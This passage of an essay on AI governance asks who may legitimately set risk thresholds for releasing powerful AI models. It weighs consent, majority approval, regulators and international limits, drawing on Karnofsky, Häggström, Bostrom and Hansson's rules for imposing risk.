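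The second premise doesn't matter for a model too weak to reach anyone's limit. The disputes are about models in what Karnofsky calls the "grey zone", where the evidence doesn't settle whether the risk is low or high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". He had hoped companies would cross that line early enough to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. Instead, he expects Anthropic to remain in the grey zone for a long time. Anyone deciding whether to approve a model during that time has to judge whether it would be worse to approve a dangerous model or to block a safe one, and they can't settle that by learning more biology.

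### Risks nobody can avoid

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that is starting to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström observes that the driver at least asks, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might endanger. Häggström admits that a model could do far more good than saving five minutes, and that nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk.

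The main objection to the third premise is that people can't avoid the consequences of delay either. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Some people warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*).

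This is a reason to count the people who would lose from delay, but it doesn't make the risk of AI easier to avoid. The comparison with surgery also supports the other side, because a surgeon who is certain that an operation is worthwhile must still ask the patient. Even patients with the same prognosis may answer differently. A man of 85 with a failing heart might accept a gamble that a healthy woman of 20 would refuse, but superintelligence would expose both of them to it.

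In an online version of the paper, Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves out important factors that would affect which timing is best overall. Häggström calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Their dispute concerns superintelligence, where the possible gains and losses are both enormous. Delay is a weaker objection to an ordinary threshold for biological weapons, since a developer can block a narrow range of questions and still release the model on time.

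### Consent in ordinary life

People constantly impose risks on one another without asking. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian there will die. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing it no longer violates a person's rights. A cut-off of zero would forbid driving, but a cut-off above zero is hard to justify in a theory that treats stealing even a penny as a violation.

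*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to keep such a right from forbidding almost every action. One is to say that only risks above some threshold violate it, and the other is to allow the risk but require compensation. Both have serious practical problems, and the right seems untenable unless somebody can explain where the threshold should be. Philosophers who defend the right therefore have much the same problem as AI developers, who also need to justify their thresholds. Compensation is also a poor remedy for a pandemic, because the dead can't receive it and the company responsible might not be able to pay the survivors.

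In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks when it can be overridden. He tries four rules, each of which corrects a fault in the one before.

Under the first, a person may be exposed to a risk if somebody gets a greater benefit. Hansson uses the example of a gas leak in a factory to show what is wrong with relying on totals. A repairman sent in to fix the leak would have a 90 percent chance of dying. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 percent chance of dying, so about ten would die. Adding up the deaths favours sending the repairman, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to treat one man so unfairly.

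The second rule requires that the person exposed to a risk receive a benefit that outweighs it. That would stop nearly all traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from most of the cars that pass her. The third allows people to exchange the same risk, so she may drive past other people's homes if they may drive past hers. The fourth allows them to exchange different risks. A factory may expose her to risk even if she never buys its products, provided that the social system of risk-taking works to her advantage. Hansson considers even this rule problematic, but it explains why driving can be acceptable without each pedestrian's consent.

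AI in its present form fits the fourth rule badly. A person in Kenya can't impose a comparable risk on a developer in California, and she may never be able to afford the medicines its model helps to discover. The system might still work to her advantage if the benefits reached her and the risk stayed low, but the company that profits from the risk isn't a reliable judge of whether those conditions are met. Similarly, drivers don't set their own speed limits, and pedestrians' safety depends partly on legislators who make drivers pass a test and carry insurance.

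The size of the possible disaster also weakens the comparison with driving. Traffic deaths are numerous enough that a government can predict roughly how many lives a seat-belt law will save. Hansson points out that an extreme event such as a nuclear war can't average out like this, however many other decisions people make well. The same is true of a pandemic that kills a large part of the population.

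Premise 4 is therefore too broad if it means that each person must agree to every risk. McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* starts from the more moderate view that some risks need the consent of the person exposed and others don't. The premise can be narrowed to fit this view, so that a large, one-sided risk that people can't escape needs the approval of someone who has the authority to act for them and doesn't profit from the risk.

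### Authority without consensus

The fifth premise would make that approval almost impossible to get. If everyone affected had to consent, one person could stop her neighbours from driving or heating their homes with coal, and they could stop her too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk calls the result "a society of stalemates".

Philosophers have tried to replace actual consent with the agreement people would reach if they didn't know what position they would have in society. John Rawls argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi thought they would choose whatever gave them the best prospects on average. If an AI model would help most people a little but greatly increase a few people's chance of dying in an epidemic, Harsanyi's rule might allow its release, while Rawls's might not. Imagining the agreement doesn't produce a threshold,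 because people would first have to agree on which rule to use.

Elected legislatures and accountable regulators already authorize risks that many citizens reject. Opponents of embryo research didn't consent to the 14-day limit, and residents near American nuclear plants never voted on the safety goals. In both cases, people could object in public, and an elected body could change the rule. Even Häggström rejects requiring every person's informed consent to a large engineering project, since anyone could then veto it. He says AI companies instead need "democratically legitimate collective consent", given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. That standard is demanding, but a majority could meet it without a consensus.

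One good reply is that a legislature can authorize a risk only for its own citizens. People elsewhere would need their own governments to agree to an international limit, or at least to have a say in it. Until then, a national threshold's authority is incomplete, though better than a company's.

The other reply is that losing voters usually accept a decision partly because they may win next time. A parliament that sets a speed limit too high can lower it the following year, but no parliament could reverse human extinction. This is a good reason to require more than a bare majority before anyone takes a risk of that kind. Many countries require two thirds of the legislature to change their constitutions, for example, though that is still far from consensus.

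Someone must also have authority over the total risk from all developers, as the moving-baseline example showed. Häggström discusses a "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest probability of human extinction a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release, because if each new model carried a separate 2 percent risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 releases.

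### Who benefits from disagreement

A consensus requirement gives a veto to whoever prefers the default. People who want no limits could block a new limit, and people who want no superintelligence could keep the ban proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence in place. The same requirement can therefore lead to reckless or extremely cautious policy, depending on the default.

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, reports that the policy writer Dean Ball objected to a ban "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. Ball said he would have kept silent if the statement had simply opposed superintelligence for ever. A reader of the post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the statement's two conditions. Mowshowitz doesn't think anyone can prove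 superintelligence safe. He would instead reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because not building it also has large downsides. Supporters of the ban would still have to decide what level is acceptable.

Making public approval a condition would also give companies a stronger reason to influence it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, recalls hearing there that the company needed to "sell the public" on human-level AI, or people would be angry and stop the company from building it. Companies are entitled to make their case, but agreement that rests mainly on a developer's account of the risks is weak authorization. Voters would also need information from people with less to gain.

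Countries can also veto each other's limits by ignoring them. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a ban on superintelligence by one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that Alibaba's chief executive had announced more than $53 billion of investment on the way to superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites this argument but contends that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium. If that is right, governments could agree without sharing values, as long as each saw that a race would leave it worse off.

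A better arrangement would let an accountable body set a provisional limit and let an ordinary majority vote change it. Neither side would then gain by refusing to agree. A change that couldn't be undone might need a larger majority.

### Urgency and learning by revision

Getting outside approval takes time. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that reaching some consensus on the full range of AI risks, and building solid practices around it, could take decades. American nuclear regulators took about three decades to settle on numerical goals. It may also be impossible to get solid evidence about the most dangerous AI models until they exist, and by then the danger may be serious.

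Karnofsky therefore recommends that companies develop risk management as they develop products, by publishing an early version, seeing what goes wrong, and improving it. He calls the first safety frameworks a sort of "minimum viable product" and admits that they will often be poorly explained and justified. He thinks governments should encourage this process instead of choosing between detailed rules and waiting. Critics could usefully ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the questions it has listed as open.

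By 2026 Karnofsky had some evidence for this approach. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to certain kinds of misuse without something very like its policy, because the published goal led people in many departments to work on the same problem. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort. Anthropic presents version 3.0 of the policy as the product of more than two years' experience. Karnofsky defends the revision as correcting design faults, but he helped write the policy and so is not a neutral judge of it.

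The early thresholds have also been harder to change than Karnofsky expected. He complains that people treated Anthropic's first policy as a "sacred cow", and says he would have argued for a far less ambitious one if he had foreseen this. Provisional choices can also become law. GovAI notes that American and European legislators built on the companies' frameworks, and Karnofsky has noticed that legislators find it much easier to require what developers already do. A danger that companies leave out of their early frameworks may therefore be harder to add later, although the EU did put manipulation on its list.

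Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, as Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. This suggests the opposite worry, that companies will relax a threshold as soon as it restricts them. Both worries can be justified, because the general design of the frameworks has lasted and spread even though that promise is gone.

Learning by revision also requires that people survive their mistakes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that much harder control problems will probably appear only once AI is so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. Its proposed agreement would therefore stop progress before AI can automate AI research. Revision is more reasonable for lesser dangers. A company that finds its classifiers miss a type of question can usually fix them before much harm results,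 though it can't recall a model whose weights it has published.

Urgency is thus a good argument for letting companies act before anyone has agreed, but the argument is stronger for adding safeguards than for relaxing them. A company can tighten a provisional threshold overnight, but it could be required to explain any loosening to a regulator and wait for approval. Karnofsky would probably object that this makes bad rules harder to remove, and he is right that a rigid rule can waste effort that would reduce more risk elsewhere. The regulator could reduce that waste by approving a looser threshold when the company offers a better safeguard in exchange.

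### Three test cases

Suppose the director of the NSA sets a secret threshold for cyber ability and happens to put it in exactly the right place. The officials who apply it agree on what it means, and it may stop dangerous releases. But nobody outside can tell whether the threshold is accurate or careless. Hansson mentions a similar case, in which the Pentagon secretly assigned values to two possible mistakes, launching a nuclear strike by accident and failing to respond to an attack, and used them to design its command systems. Those values play the same role as C and L in the earlier calculation, and citizens had no chance to dispute them.

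Most people would want somebody independent to check the threshold in either case, even if it were right, which suggests that being right is not enough. The check need not involve the whole public. A committee of elected representatives could see the secret figures and question the officials, which would make the threshold much more legitimate. Publishing the criterion while keeping the tests secret would add further legitimacy.

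Suppose 80 percent of voters support a threshold that allows the release of models that can coach a novice through making a pathogen, because they want the medical advances. Suppose also that biologists think this threshold is reckless and expect it to cause one additional attack every five years.

If the voters expect one attack in a century, they have agreed to a risk they don't understand. If they know the biologists' estimate and accept it, the experts can no longer say that the public has the facts wrong, and they have no special authority to overrule its values. But the other 20 percent, and people in other countries, would still face a severe risk for the majority's benefit. Hansson's fourth rule would require the system to work to these people's advantage too. Majority agreement is therefore not sufficient, although full consensus isn't necessary either. The vote also wouldn't oblige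 a company to release the model, and the company could still add safeguards if it did.

In the third case, two companies have the same evidence but set different thresholds. Like the two people in the earlier calculation, both put the probability of danger at 4 percent, but one adds safeguards above 1 percent and the other above 10 percent. If both publish their cut-offs, nobody needs to be confused about what their thresholds mean.

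The public, however, is exposed to the risk that the looser threshold allows. An attacker will use the second company's model, and the first company's customers will put up with restrictions that prevent little harm. Unless more testing leads the companies to agree, only someone with authority over both can resolve the difference. A regulator could require safeguards above, say, 3 percent and let either company be stricter, without needing the companies or the public to agree that 3 percent is correct.

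### Meaning, legitimacy and effect

A threshold has a clear meaning only if the people who apply it and the people who rely on the result understand it the same way. Specialists can usually reach that shared understanding without the public, except perhaps for a disputed harm such as manipulation. Even then, a legislature can adopt one definition for the purpose of a law, as legislatures have done with death, while people still disagree about what the word means.

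The argument for requiring consensus is strongest on legitimacy, but even there it doesn't show that consensus is necessary. A company may decide alone to be more careful, but not that a severe risk to strangers is acceptable, even if its tests are excellent and its risk estimate is right. For that, it needs approval from a body that can refuse, that doesn't profit from the model, and that the people at risk can influence. No existing regulator answers to everyone a pathogen could reach, so some of the people at risk would still have no influence over the decision. Governments therefore have reason to negotiate common limits and, in the meantime, to give foreign deaths the same weight as domestic ones.

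A threshold is effective when those who can break it or enforce it agree to it. Public support helps if it makes governments act, but it hasn't done so reliably. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the Future of Life Institute's finding that most Americans want superintelligence held back. But in Karnofsky's experience, policymakers care a great deal about which safety practices are feasible without unduly slowing the industry. Even a secret threshold could prevent more attacks than a popular one if the government enforced only the secret one.
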